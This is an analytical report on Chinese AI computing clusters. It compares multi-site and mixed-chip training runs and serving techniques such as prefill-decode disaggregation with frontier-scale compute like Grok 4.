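Most of the published results from Sugon 8000 are scientific. They include a ten-day global weather forecast at 5 km resolution, which took about an hour, and a model of sediment and water levels in the Yellow River. Sugon says it has optimised more than 300 applications for the machine, including language models, but the reports don't identify a language model trained on it.

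In July, Xataka noted that more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 cards but found no public example of a job on all 100,000. A later Global Times article, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, says that more than 20 applications now run on the full system. It doesn't say whether any of them trains a language model.

Day to day, the cluster seems to be used mainly as a shared machine. Xataka's later article reports that Sugon 8000 is close to full load with more than 6,000 tasks running at once, which is an average of at most 17 accelerators per task. This work is useful, but it provides little evidence of how well 100,000 accelerators would train one model together.

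Global Times calls the system "heterogeneous" in the supercomputing sense, because it combines scientific computing with AI. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers for accuracy, while a finished language model can run on 8-bit ones. The machine supports this whole range, according to *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (Global Times, 2026). Its six types of core chip don't show that it mixes accelerators, since a cluster also needs general-purpose processors and network chips.

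### Other large clusters

Several other Chinese companies have built or announced clusters of at least 10,000 domestic chips. They are at very different stages:

| Cluster | Size | Stage | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Over 50,000 chips, almost certainly Ascend | In use | LongCat-2.0 |
| Sugon 8000 | 100,000 | In use | None identified |
| Baidu | 34,000 Kunlun chips | Switched on in April 2025 | Ernie 5.1, trained on Kunlun chips |
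| iFlytek, Feixing-1 | 10,000 Ascend chips | In use | Spark models |
| iFlytek, Feixing-2 | 30,000 Ascend chips planned | First three phases in use by June 2026 | None identified |
| Alibaba | 10,000 of its own PPU chips | Shown on state television in September 2025 | None identified |
| China Telecom, Greater Bay Area | 10,000, in supernodes | In use by August 2026 | None identified |
| SenseTime | Five clusters of over 10,000 each | Planned within two years | None |

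The details for Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba come from Shuzhi Qianxian, those for China Telecom from HK01, and those for SenseTime from Global Times. The same Shuzhi Qianxian article reports that the chip maker Moore Threads and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used a smaller cluster, of about 1,000 Moore Threads chips, to train RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model with 8 billion parameters.

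A cluster's size is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. In November 2025, seven months after switching on the 34,000-chip cluster, Baidu announced a model trained on 5,000 Kunlun chips. Baidu may have used more to train Ernie 5.1, but knowing that it used Kunlun chips doesn't show how many ran at once.

More clusters are likely to be built, because the government's 2026 work report, according to ECNS, lists very large AI clusters as a national priority. A China Telecom manager told Chinese media that the Greater Bay Area cluster can cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, though this is an estimate and not the result of a completed run.

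### Objections to very large domestic clusters

Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, calls supernodes "a workaround, not a cure" for the shortage of computing power. It says that only a few vendors have deployed them commercially at scale, that many systems are still prototypes, and that the lasting solution is better chip manufacturing, packaging and software. Supernodes do not solve the supply problem, because using more chips for the same work puts extra pressure on limited production. However, LongCat-2.0 shows that they are already good enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP.

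Engineers also say these clusters are difficult to use. A practitioner quoted in xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* said Chinese cards often have less memory and slower links, so developers need more of them and get lower utilisation. An industry source told Zhao that training on Chinese clusters is not very stable and that many operators are missing or need special optimisation.

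Adapting software to Chinese chips has taken a lot of work. Meituan began in 2023 with about a thousand cards. When iFlytek moved to Ascend chips the same year, Huawei assigned several hundred people to help, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters. Few customers could expect that much support. Later users should need less because they can reuse some of the operators and fixes, but Meituan has released its code for serving the model, not its full training system.

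Cost is harder to judge because Meituan hasn't said what its cluster cost. Guo Tao, an investor Zhao interviewed, argues that Chinese chips are becoming better value as more companies use them. That may be true of the purchase price, but at 19% utilisation a developer needs about twice as many chips as at 40% to do the same work, and the electricity to run them.

Another concern is that there won't be enough demand to fill such large machines. Figures for Zhengzhou suggest there is enough demand there, but they come from Sugon itself and mostly reflect small jobs. Small jobs can fill a cluster even if no customer needs 100,000 accelerators at once, and several smaller clusters could have served the same users.

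### Which route developers choose

The largest published models trained on Chinese chips all seem to come from clusters that use only one maker's chips. LongCat-2.0, Ernie 5.1 and iFlytek's Spark models were all trained this way. Even China Telecom, which ran the training tests over 120 and 500 km of fibre, has built a 10,000-card cluster at one site for trillion-parameter models.

Many developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Shuzhi Qianxian cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware, and suggests that DeepSeek did so to save time and keep using its existing software. Meituan, by contrast, wanted a secure supply of chips. It already had close ties with Huawei and was one of the largest internet companies buying Ascend chips.

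Few companies can get tens of thousands of matching chips from Huawei, and those few have little reason to accept the extra engineering of a mixed or multi-site run. Such runs make more sense for organisations that already own several smaller or mismatched clusters, as the Di-PS team did.

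## Serving models on mixed chips and across sites

Serving a model on mixed chips is easier than training one on them, because copies of a served model never have to wait for one another. Operators can also split a single request between two types of chip, because processing a prompt and generating an answer place different demands on hardware.

### Whole copies on different chips

DeepSeek appears to run separate copies of its V4.1 Flash model on different makers' chips. On 1 December 2026, it published figures from its live service on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on a competing chip it didn't name. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that the industry widely assumes the unnamed chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

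| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed per request | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Income per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

An Ascend card therefore earned 37% as much as its competitor. Chips this unequal would need careful balancing in a shared training run, but when serving a model the operator only has to send the slower ones fewer requests. The figures come from DeepSeek itself and cover one busy afternoon. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that they also leave out the price of the chips and the cost of running them, so they don't show which chip is cheaper to use.

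Serving a model on chips from two makers requires software that works on both. DeepSeek's serving framework, DeepInfer, supports Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend hardware, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*.

### Prefill and decode

Engineers call reading the prompt prefill and writing the answer decode. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer.

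Prefill and decode both take about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, but they differ in how often the chips have to read the parameters from memory. In prefill, the chips can apply each parameter they read to thousands of tokens, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, they read all the parameters again for every new token, which is 200 GB for a dense model with 100 billion parameters. For a single request, that works out at one operation per byte, while an Nvidia A100 can do roughly 150 operations in the time it takes to read a byte.

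Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, so export rules that limit only arithmetic would restrict decode less than prefill. Operators can raise efficiency by decoding many requests together, because reading the parameters once then produces a token for each request. However, the chips must also read each request's own stored data at every step.

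Many operators now run the two phases on separate groups of chips, an arrangement known as prefill-decode disaggregation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, a paper from Infinigence-AI and Tsinghua University, compared chips from five unnamed makers with a server of eight Nvidia H100s:

| Chip | Model | Prefill speed relative to H100 | Decode speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GLM-5 | 57% | 39% |
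| B | GLM-5 | 44% | 16% |
| C | GLM-4.7 | 42% | 56% |
| D | GLM-4.7 | 25% | 4% |
| E | GLM-5 | 81% | 210% |

Using Chip E only for decode could waste much of its capacity, even though it is an obvious candidate for that work. Suppose each request takes an H100 server one second of prefill and one second of decode. One H100 server and one Chip E server would together complete 1.08 requests per second if each handled whole requests. If the H100 server did all the prefill and the Chip E server did all the decode, the rate would fall to 1.0, because the Chip E server would be idle more than half the time. Letting the Chip E server spend 38% of its time on prefill would raise the rate to 1.31, ignoring the time to move data between the servers.

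Chips with such complementary strengths may also be uncommon. *Cronus* (2025), a paper on serving with mixed GPUs, notes that most high-end GPUs have both faster arithmetic and higher memory bandwidth than lower-end ones. The phase that runs on the weaker chip can then delay the other.

### The key-value cache

When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the prefill chips have to send the key-value cache to the decode chips before those can continue the answer. The cache holds two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model's attention layers calculate during prefill. These layers relate tokens to one another, using the keys to find earlier tokens that are relevant to a later one and the values to take information from them. The keys and values are stored so that the chips don't have to recalculate them for each new token.

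In an ordinary model, its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values, and the heads are parts of a layer that work in parallel. A model with 96 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 16 bits, needs

2 × 96 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 393,216 bytes

or about 0.39 MB per token. A prompt of 32,000 tokens produces 12.6 GB, which takes 10 seconds to send at 10 Gbps and a quarter of a second at 400 Gbps. The cache travels in one direction and only once per request, so the delay of long-distance fibre hardly matters. Bandwidth matters a great deal, because the user may be waiting for the transfer.

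Chips from different makers may also store the cache differently. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversion method from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. The method flattens the cache into one long list before sending it, then rearranges it to suit the receiving chip. It can also merge or split the data when prefill and decode divide layers among different numbers of chips. For example, if four chips share each layer during prefill and two during decode, each receiving chip combines the slices from two senders.

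ZTE's system passes the cache through the servers' main memory, which HetCCL bypasses. HetCCL's developers, Wang and colleagues, tested it with 100 requests to Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, running prefill and decode on separate chips. Compared with passing the cache through main memory, HetCCL cut the wait for the first token by 65% and raised output by 19%.

In the test, users waited up to 30% longer for the first token with a mix of Nvidia and Vendor 3 chips than with two Nvidia A800s, and throughput was 33% lower. The HetCCL team attributes this to the hardware's processing speed, not to communication. Mixing could still benefit an owner who already has both types, but a buyer with a free choice would have done better with two A800s.

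### Attention designs that shrink the cache

The 10-second transfer in the example would make many remote services too slow. Newer models can shorten it with hybrid attention, which uses full attention in only some layers. The other layers keep a fixed-size summary or look only at recent tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing with the prompt.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the company that develops the Kimi models, measures the effect as

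cache size ÷ prefill time

which is the rate at which a prefill server produces data for the link. Prefill chips have to wait if the link can't carry this much. With 32,000-token prompts, a server of eight Nvidia H200s produced:

| Model | Limited-memory layers per full-attention layer | Cache data produced |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | None | 59.9 Gbps |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 33.4 Gbps |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 8.3 Gbps |
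| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5 | 4.7 Gbps |
| Kimi Linear | 3 | 3.9 Gbps |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 7 | 2.6 Gbps |

At these rates, 512 H200s would send 3.8 Tbps with MiniMax-M2.5 but only about 170 Gbps with Ring-2.5-1T. Slower chips would need less bandwidth because they take longer to produce the same cache, just as slow chips make multi-site training look more efficient.

DeepSeek-V4 compresses older tokens instead. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving software SGLang, describes layers that keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed and shrink the cache for the full text by a factor of 4 or 128. Figures in the PDD paper imply that a 64,000-token prompt needs about 0.29 GB of cache with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model in the worked example would need 25 GB, nearly 90 times as much.

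### Moonshot's separate prefill cluster

Moonshot's design sends only long prompts to a remote cluster. Prefill time grows faster than the cache as prompts get longer, so long prompts give the fast chips more work for each byte they send. On an internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, lengthening the prompt from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplied prefill time by 4.0 and cache size by 3.3. Short prompts also make poor use of powerful chips.

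The case study used 32 H200s for remote prefill and 64 H20s for everything else, with a link of about 100 Gbps between the two clusters. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has much less arithmetic power than the H200 but still has high memory bandwidth, so it suits decode.

If a share *p* of requests goes to the remote cluster, the whole system can handle

min( remote prefill rate / p, local prefill rate / (1 − p), decode rate )

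requests per second. Moonshot's planners set the dividing line at 19,400 tokens, not counting text already in the cache. That sent 49.6% of requests to the H200s. The remote cluster could prefill 1.61 long prompts per second and the local one 1.64 short prompts, so each side could support a total of about 3.2 requests per second. Decode had room for 3.9.

| Arrangement | Requests per second | Average wait for the first token |
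|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s for both phases | 2.11 | 4.44 s |
| H200s for all prefill, H20s for all decode | 2.45 | 1.74 s |
| H200s for long prompts, H20s for the rest | 3.24 | 2.22 s |

The second arrangement has the same weakness as the strict split between the H100s and Chip E. Its decode chips could handle 6.25 requests per second, but prefill supplied only 2.45.

The selective arrangement is 54% faster than the H20s alone, but much of this gain comes from replacing 32 chips with more powerful ones. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports an advantage of about 15% at equal cost. The paper calculates these results from the measured speed of each phase rather than measuring the whole service. The calculation assumes that requests arrive evenly, although the paper identifies bursts of traffic as one of the main practical difficulties.

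The bandwidth result looks more reliable. Remote prefill would send about 13 Gbps on average, leaving most of the link free for bursts. However, the calculation does not depend on Chinese chips, and both chip types in the case study came from Nvidia.

### Starting the answer before the cache arrives

PDD, the Infinigence-AI system, works with a much narrower link. In its main test, which served DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 344 H100s at one data centre handled prefill and 256 H200s at another did most of the decode. A 20 Gbps link connected the two sites.

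The design relies on repeated prompts, which are common with AI agents because they carry out tasks in many steps and often send the same growing conversation back to the model. In the traffic that Wang and colleagues studied for PDD, an average of 90% of each prompt was already in the cache, and DeepSeek's live figure was 97.2%. If the decode site keeps the earlier part, only the new part has to cross the link. For 80 requests per second with 64,000 tokens each, this reduces traffic from more than 180 Gbps to about 18 Gbps.

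A minority of requests have little cached text, which the average does not show. In a test at that load, the median transfer took a quarter of a second, but the slowest 1% took almost 19 seconds or longer. For these requests, a small group of chips at the prefill site starts generating the answer while the cache crosses the link.

The remote chips then take over partway through. The extra cache for 100 new tokens is 4.6 MB, so PDD sends the tokens themselves, which take up 1.5 KB, and the remote chips recalculate the cache in about 0.3 seconds. The relay chips generated only 6.2% of all output tokens. With them, 90% of requests received their first token within 9.8 seconds, compared with 18.3 seconds without.

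The Infinigence team also compared PDD with 704 H100s at one site. PDD handled 11.5 requests per second, compared with 9.0 for the H100s, on hardware that cost about 4–7% less. The team calculated that this made PDD 32–38% better value. The gain probably comes mostly from using H200s for decode, since each copy of the model needed two H200 servers instead of three H100 servers. The result shows that better-matched chips can still help over a slow link. The team didn't test the same mixture at a single site, so the result doesn't show how much the distance reduces performance.

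That cost may be small for this kind of traffic. At the team's prices, the two 10 Gbps lines would make up less than 1% of the total. The full test also used less of the link's capacity than the transfer test did, because 11.5 requests per second would produce under 3 Gbps of new cache data on average. Prompts with less repetition would be harder to serve this way. If only half of each prompt were cached, 80 requests per second would need about 90 Gbps.

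### Systems for Chinese chips

Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) applies the same idea to the company's MTT S5000 chip, which handles prefill while an unnamed GPU handles decode. The test model is GLM-5.2. The system uses SGLang to manage the two phases and Mooncake, cache software that Moonshot helped develop, to move data between servers. If both chips use the same block size, layout and number format, they can pass the cache without converting it. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

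Shanghai AI Laboratory extended DeepLink from training to serving in March 2026. DigiTimes' *China's DeepLink unifies heterogeneous chips to boost AI computing power* describes the hybrid inference system as a breakthrough in integrating China's AI computing infrastructure. The announcement suggests that Chinese laboratories want to serve models on chips from several makers at once, but it doesn't establish how fast or economical DeepLink is.

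### Reinforcement learning between training and serving

Reinforcement learning usually follows the initial training on text. The model generates several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is the same kind of work as serving a model, so mixed or remote chips can do it while one cluster of identical chips updates the model.

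The answers take up little bandwidth. A round of 1,000 problems, with 16 answers of 8,000 tokens each per problem, produces 128 million tokens, or about 0.5 GB at four bytes per token. Sending the updated parameters back to the chips that generate the answers is the larger transfer. At 10 Gbps, it takes 160 seconds for a model the size of the one in the Di-PS run. The chips can keep generating answers with the old parameters during the transfer.

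Some answers then come from an outdated version of the model. The update can correct for this by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each token, but the correction becomes less reliable the more the versions differ. Different chips can cause a similar mismatch even with identical parameters, because small rounding differences can build up over a long answer.

In reinforcement learning, generating text takes only about a third as many operations per token as updating the model, but it can still take most of the time because decoding uses so little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. An operator could therefore move much of the work to other chips or sites. The updates would still need a cluster that can train the whole model, and the model would need its initial training before reinforcement learning could begin.

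## How the published runs compare with frontier-scale training

Mixed chips spread across sites are well suited to serving models, but training the largest models on them is much harder. Frontier-scale training means runs about as large as the largest any company has done. Only two of the main Chinese runs described so far produced a finished model, and both runs were far below that size.

### The cases side by side

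| Run | Chips | Sites and links | Model (parameters) | Training tokens | Training compute | Efficiency | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 1,024 of four types | One | 100 billion | Speed test | Not given | 104% of the chips' combined separate speed | No |
| HETHUB | 768 of two types | One | 70 billion | Speed test | Not given | 92% of the same measure | No |
| HetCCL | 16 to 64 of two types | One | 8 billion | Speed test | Not given | 95% with 16 chips, at most 60% with 64 | No |
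| China Telecom | 1,024 GPUs | Two, 3.2 Tbps over 500 km | 177 billion | Not given | Not given | 97–99% of single-site speed | None identified |
| GeoPipe | 64 of one type | Three, 3.2 Tbps over 120 km | 72 billion | Speed test | Not given | Steps 9% shorter than with an ordinary schedule | No |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 24 of one type | Two, over 2,000 km | 101 billion, mixture-of-experts | Speed test | Not given | 89–98% of single-site speed | No |
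| Di-PS | Up to 10,112, at least three types | Nine clusters, 10–25 Gbps | 100 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6% of time on exchanges, about 15% utilisation | Yes |
| DiLoCoX | 160 of one type | Simulated, 1 Gbps | 107 billion | About 70 million (estimate) | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (estimate) | About 5% utilisation | No |
| LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000 of one type | Apparently one | 1.6 trillion, 48 billion active | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9–19% utilisation | Yes |

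Baidu's Baige and Zhejiang Lab's Nanhu have no row because neither organisation has published a mixed-chip run in enough detail.

Both finished models were trained on clusters that each used a single type of chip. No published run that combined chips from different makers in one pipeline or one AllReduce appears to have produced a finished model.

The percentages in the efficiency column aren't comparable because their baselines differ. The baseline is the same chips working separately for the mixed-chip systems, one site for the fibre tests, and another schedule over the same links for GeoPipe. A high percentage also doesn't imply high utilisation, as the Di-PS row shows.

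Most of the models have about 100 billion parameters, but the amount of text they processed differs enormously.

### The distance to the frontier

The largest known training run is still Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, which puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The American company xAI released the model in July 2025. The Di-PS run was about 1/360 of that size and LongCat-2.0 about 1/50. Dividing each run's training compute by its duration gives a speed, and from that the time it would need to match Grok 4:

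| System | Useful operations per second | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6,600 years |
| H2, four chip types | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 230 years |
| Di-PS, average | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 33 years |
| Templar, a network of computers joined over the internet | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 18 years |
| LongCat-2.0 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 years |
| One large American data centre | 3 × 10²⁰ | 19 days |

The figures for Templar and the data centre are Epoch AI's estimates from December 2025. The data centre figure is for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, running at 30% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. Training with 16-bit numbers would probably take about twice as long, which hardly changes the comparison.

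The largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and both Chinese runs would be ten times further behind than they are behind Grok 4. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has published a run of that size. In a separate projection, Epoch AI estimated from the trend that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the compute used for LongCat-2.0, by the start of 2027. The first model in its data to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025.

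If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, LongCat-2.0 is about two and a half years behind Grok 4 in training compute, and Di-PS is a little over three and a half years behind. LongCat-2.0's training compute is roughly level with the frontier of early 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Judging by its test scores, the gap in ability is much smaller, because LongCat-2.0 benefits from better methods and data.

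### Limits that any Chinese cluster faces

Most of the gap with frontier-scale training comes from the amount of computing power available and has little to do with joining sites or mixing chips. If the Di-PS clusters had run for 100 days instead of 33, at 40% utilisation instead of 15%, with no time lost to exchanges, the run would have been 8.6 times as large. Matching Grok 4 would still have required about 42 times as much computing power, from more chips or faster ones. With the same 100 days and 40% utilisation, LongCat-2.0 would still have fallen short of Grok 4 by a factor of about eight.

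Low utilisation also arises largely within individual clusters. The Di-PS clusters each trained alone for two hours at a time, so the links between them can't explain low utilisation during those hours. LongCat-2.0, which used one type of chip and supernodes, reached about the same utilisation at best.

China's total number of chips overstates the computing power available for any one training run. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations in a year. At 20% utilisation, that would be enough for four runs the size of Grok 4. But dozens of Chinese developers share these chips and use many of them to serve models rather than train them.

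Longer runs can't make up the difference either, because a developer who trains for years falls behind one who starts later with better chips and methods. According to Epoch AI, longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027. Epoch AI names training across more clusters as one way to keep compute growing, so joining sites may become more common everywhere.

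To equal a frontier developer, a laboratory would also need computing power for research beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Scattered clusters can do much of this work as separate jobs. A company that follows the leaders can skip many of the failed experiments, so it may need much less than ten times the computing power of its final run.

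### What clusters lose by training apart

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much two-stage optimisation loses because the groups' models drift apart between exchanges. Their tests covered models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each main model on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the 23 in the Di-PS run, and the groups exchanged data every 30 steps. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary data parallelism:

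| Parameters | Ordinary training | One group | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Even a single group does better than ordinary training, because the outer step adds a second, slower kind of momentum. Adding more groups worsens results, but less so as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters.

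These percentages look tiny, but loss falls very slowly as training grows. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues fitted

L ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where *L* is the loss and *N* the number of parameters. Tokens rise in proportion to *N*, so training compute rises with *N*². Making up for a higher loss therefore multiplies the compute by about

(loss ratio)²¹

A loss 1.1% higher is equivalent to needing about 25% more compute, and one 0.3% higher to about 6% more.

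The fitted curves are a poor basis for claims about models with 100 billion parameters. The curve for four groups crosses the one for ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, and the curve for eight groups crosses it at about 10 billion, so models larger than that should be better when trained in separate groups. But when Charles and colleagues trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters in four groups, the loss was still about 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. They predicted the settings for these two sizes from smaller models instead of tuning them, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

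Epoch AI interprets the same experiments more pessimistically. It estimates that a developer using eight groups instead of one needs 1.5 times as much training compute to get the same result. Extending this to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. For the nine clusters of Di-PS, the factor would be about 1.5, which would make the run equivalent to a single-site run of about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The factor could be smaller because the model was large, or larger because the clusters probably took more than 30 steps between exchanges and ran at different speeds. Charles and colleagues found that longer gaps between exchanges raised the loss, though less so for larger models.

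Adding a site also changes the training. In some tests in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), doubling the number of groups doubled the total batch and halved the number of steps. Charles and colleagues report that two-stage optimisation works better with large batches than ordinary training does, so the larger batch is less of a problem than it would be in a single cluster.

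### More data to exchange, especially with mixture-of-experts models

Larger models have more data to exchange, but they also compute for longer between exchanges. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that a run needs to spend 95% of its time computing:

| Model | Time per step | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 222 Gbps | 23 Gbps | 9 Gbps |
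| Dense, 405 billion (Llama 3) | 26 s | 324 Gbps | 34 Gbps | 13 Gbps |
| Mixture-of-experts, 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 20 s | 687 Gbps | 72 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

The 405-billion-parameter dense model has 40 times as many parameters as the smaller dense model but needs only about 1.5 times the bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 needs twice as much bandwidth as the 405-billion-parameter model because the sites exchange all its parameters, while each token uses only a small fraction of them.

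LongCat-2.0 would be even harder to train this way. Its parameters take up about 18 times as much memory as those of the Di-PS model, but each token needs only about half as much arithmetic. Every site would also need fast internal links for expert parallelism, no matter how good the fibre between sites is.

Some evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models can learn well when trained across separate groups of chips. Developers normally train these models to spread tokens evenly over the experts, but a separate group can balance only its own tokens. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, reports a test of this on a model with 2.8 billion active parameters, trained in eight groups. The model averaged 67.9 on text and 55.1 on vision, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 for ordinary training. A model with 3.8 billion active parameters gave similar results. But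 LongCat-2.0 has more than ten times as many active parameters, and nobody appears to have published a finished mixture-of-experts model of its size trained across separate clusters.

### Slow, unreliable and unfamiliar clusters

Chips in some Di-PS clusters failed far more often than in others. Cluster E had one failure for every 2,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day), while the five A clusters had one for every 56,000. At cluster E's rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a site with 50,000 about every hour. Recovery in the Di-PS run took 1.2 hours on average, so the 50,000-chip site would hardly train at all. At the A clusters' rate, that site would have a failure about once a day.

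Any large cluster has to deal with failures, and dividing the run into sites helps. Google's simulations suggest a rule of thumb that a run in ten separate groups loses about as much working time to failures as an ordinary run with a tenth as many chips. A failure disrupts more of the run when groups have to agree exactly before they continue. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the ordinary outer exchange as brittle when workers are slow or fail, and replaces it with approximate agreement. The tests covered models with up to about a billion parameters.

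Separate groups also make it easier to borrow chips for part of a run. In another Google test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on four groups of chips, with up to 12 more groups available for half of the computation. The extra groups cut training time by 38% without lowering the model's scores. With the same chips, ordinary data parallelism cut it by only 20%, and adding fewer chips made training slower, because each change in the number of chips interrupted the run. Borrowing chips this way suits owners whose clusters have spare capacity at night, but the model was far smaller than a frontier model and Google controlled all the chips.

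Engineering effort grows with the number of chip types. Even in a system like Di-PS, each extra type needs its own operators, fixes and numerical checks. H2 and HetCCL also have to make chips from different makers work together at every step, which is the hardest part to maintain as makers release new hardware. A company with one type of chip does this work only once, although iFlytek's move to Ascend chips shows that supporting even one type can take a lot of work.

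### Ten sites for 100 days

A rough calculation shows what it would take for Chinese chips at several sites to match Grok 4. Suppose ten sites each have 10,000 or 50,000 Ascend 910C cards. Each card does 135 trillion useful operations per second, as in the earlier test on 384 cards, where utilisation was 19%. The sites train a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token. Together they process 63 million tokens per step, the largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI.

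| | 10,000 cards per site | 50,000 cards per site |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute in 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compared with Grok 4 | 23% | 117% |
| Model | 5 trillion parameters | 11 trillion parameters |
| Training text | 39 trillion tokens | 88 trillion tokens |
| Time for 100 training steps | 23 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Sending and receiving all parameters at 25 Gbps | 107 minutes | 235 minutes |
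| The same at 400 Gbps | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The same at 3.2 Tbps | 50 seconds | 2 minutes |

The 10–25 Gbps links in Di-PS would be far too slow for frontier-scale training. Even with two hours between exchanges, the larger sites would spend more time waiting than training. They would take almost 1,200 steps in those two hours, compared with 30 in the main scaling tests. Model copies at faster sites diverge sooner, so the sites would need more frequent exchanges as well as larger ones.

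With China Telecom's 3.2 Tbps of bandwidth, an exchange every 100 steps would lengthen the smaller run by about 4% and the larger by about 18%. Using 4-bit compression and continuing to train during the exchange, as in DiLoCoX, could remove most of this delay, with some risk to the model's quality.

Synchronous training, with an exchange at every step, would avoid the drift entirely. Keeping the added time to 5% would require about 110 Tbps per link for the smaller run and 570 Tbps for the larger. That is 36 to 180 times the capacity of China Telecom's link, but it would not take an unreasonable amount of fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibres can carry about 51 Tbps, so three pairs would be enough for the smaller run and twelve for the larger.

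The training compute figures in the table do not subtract the loss from splitting training across separate groups. Epoch AI puts this loss at a factor of 1.5 for eight groups. If it rises to about 1.6 for ten, the larger run would be equivalent to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site. Failures would reduce this further, while better software could raise it. Engineers in Shenzhen reported 30% utilisation when they adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, the larger run would reach 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the same deductions.

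Chips are the harder requirement. The larger run needs 500,000 cards, about 60% of the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in China in 2025. The smaller run needs 100,000, as many as Sugon 8000 already has at one site. If Sugon's speed figure refers to 16-bit numbers, that cluster could do about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 20% utilisation, without any exchanges between sites. Ten sites of 10,000 cards would therefore make sense mainly for owners who already have them. Joining sites makes more sense at 500,000 cards, because no Chinese company is known to have that many at one site.

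### American companies can join sites too

Multi-site training gives China no special advantage, because American companies use it too, with more chips and often much faster links. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings with data parallelism, and Nvidia tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centres that can train one model across distant regions.

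Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 Gbps. These were slower than the Di-PS links, but the model was an eighth of the size, so the Chinese run remains the larger demonstration of this method.

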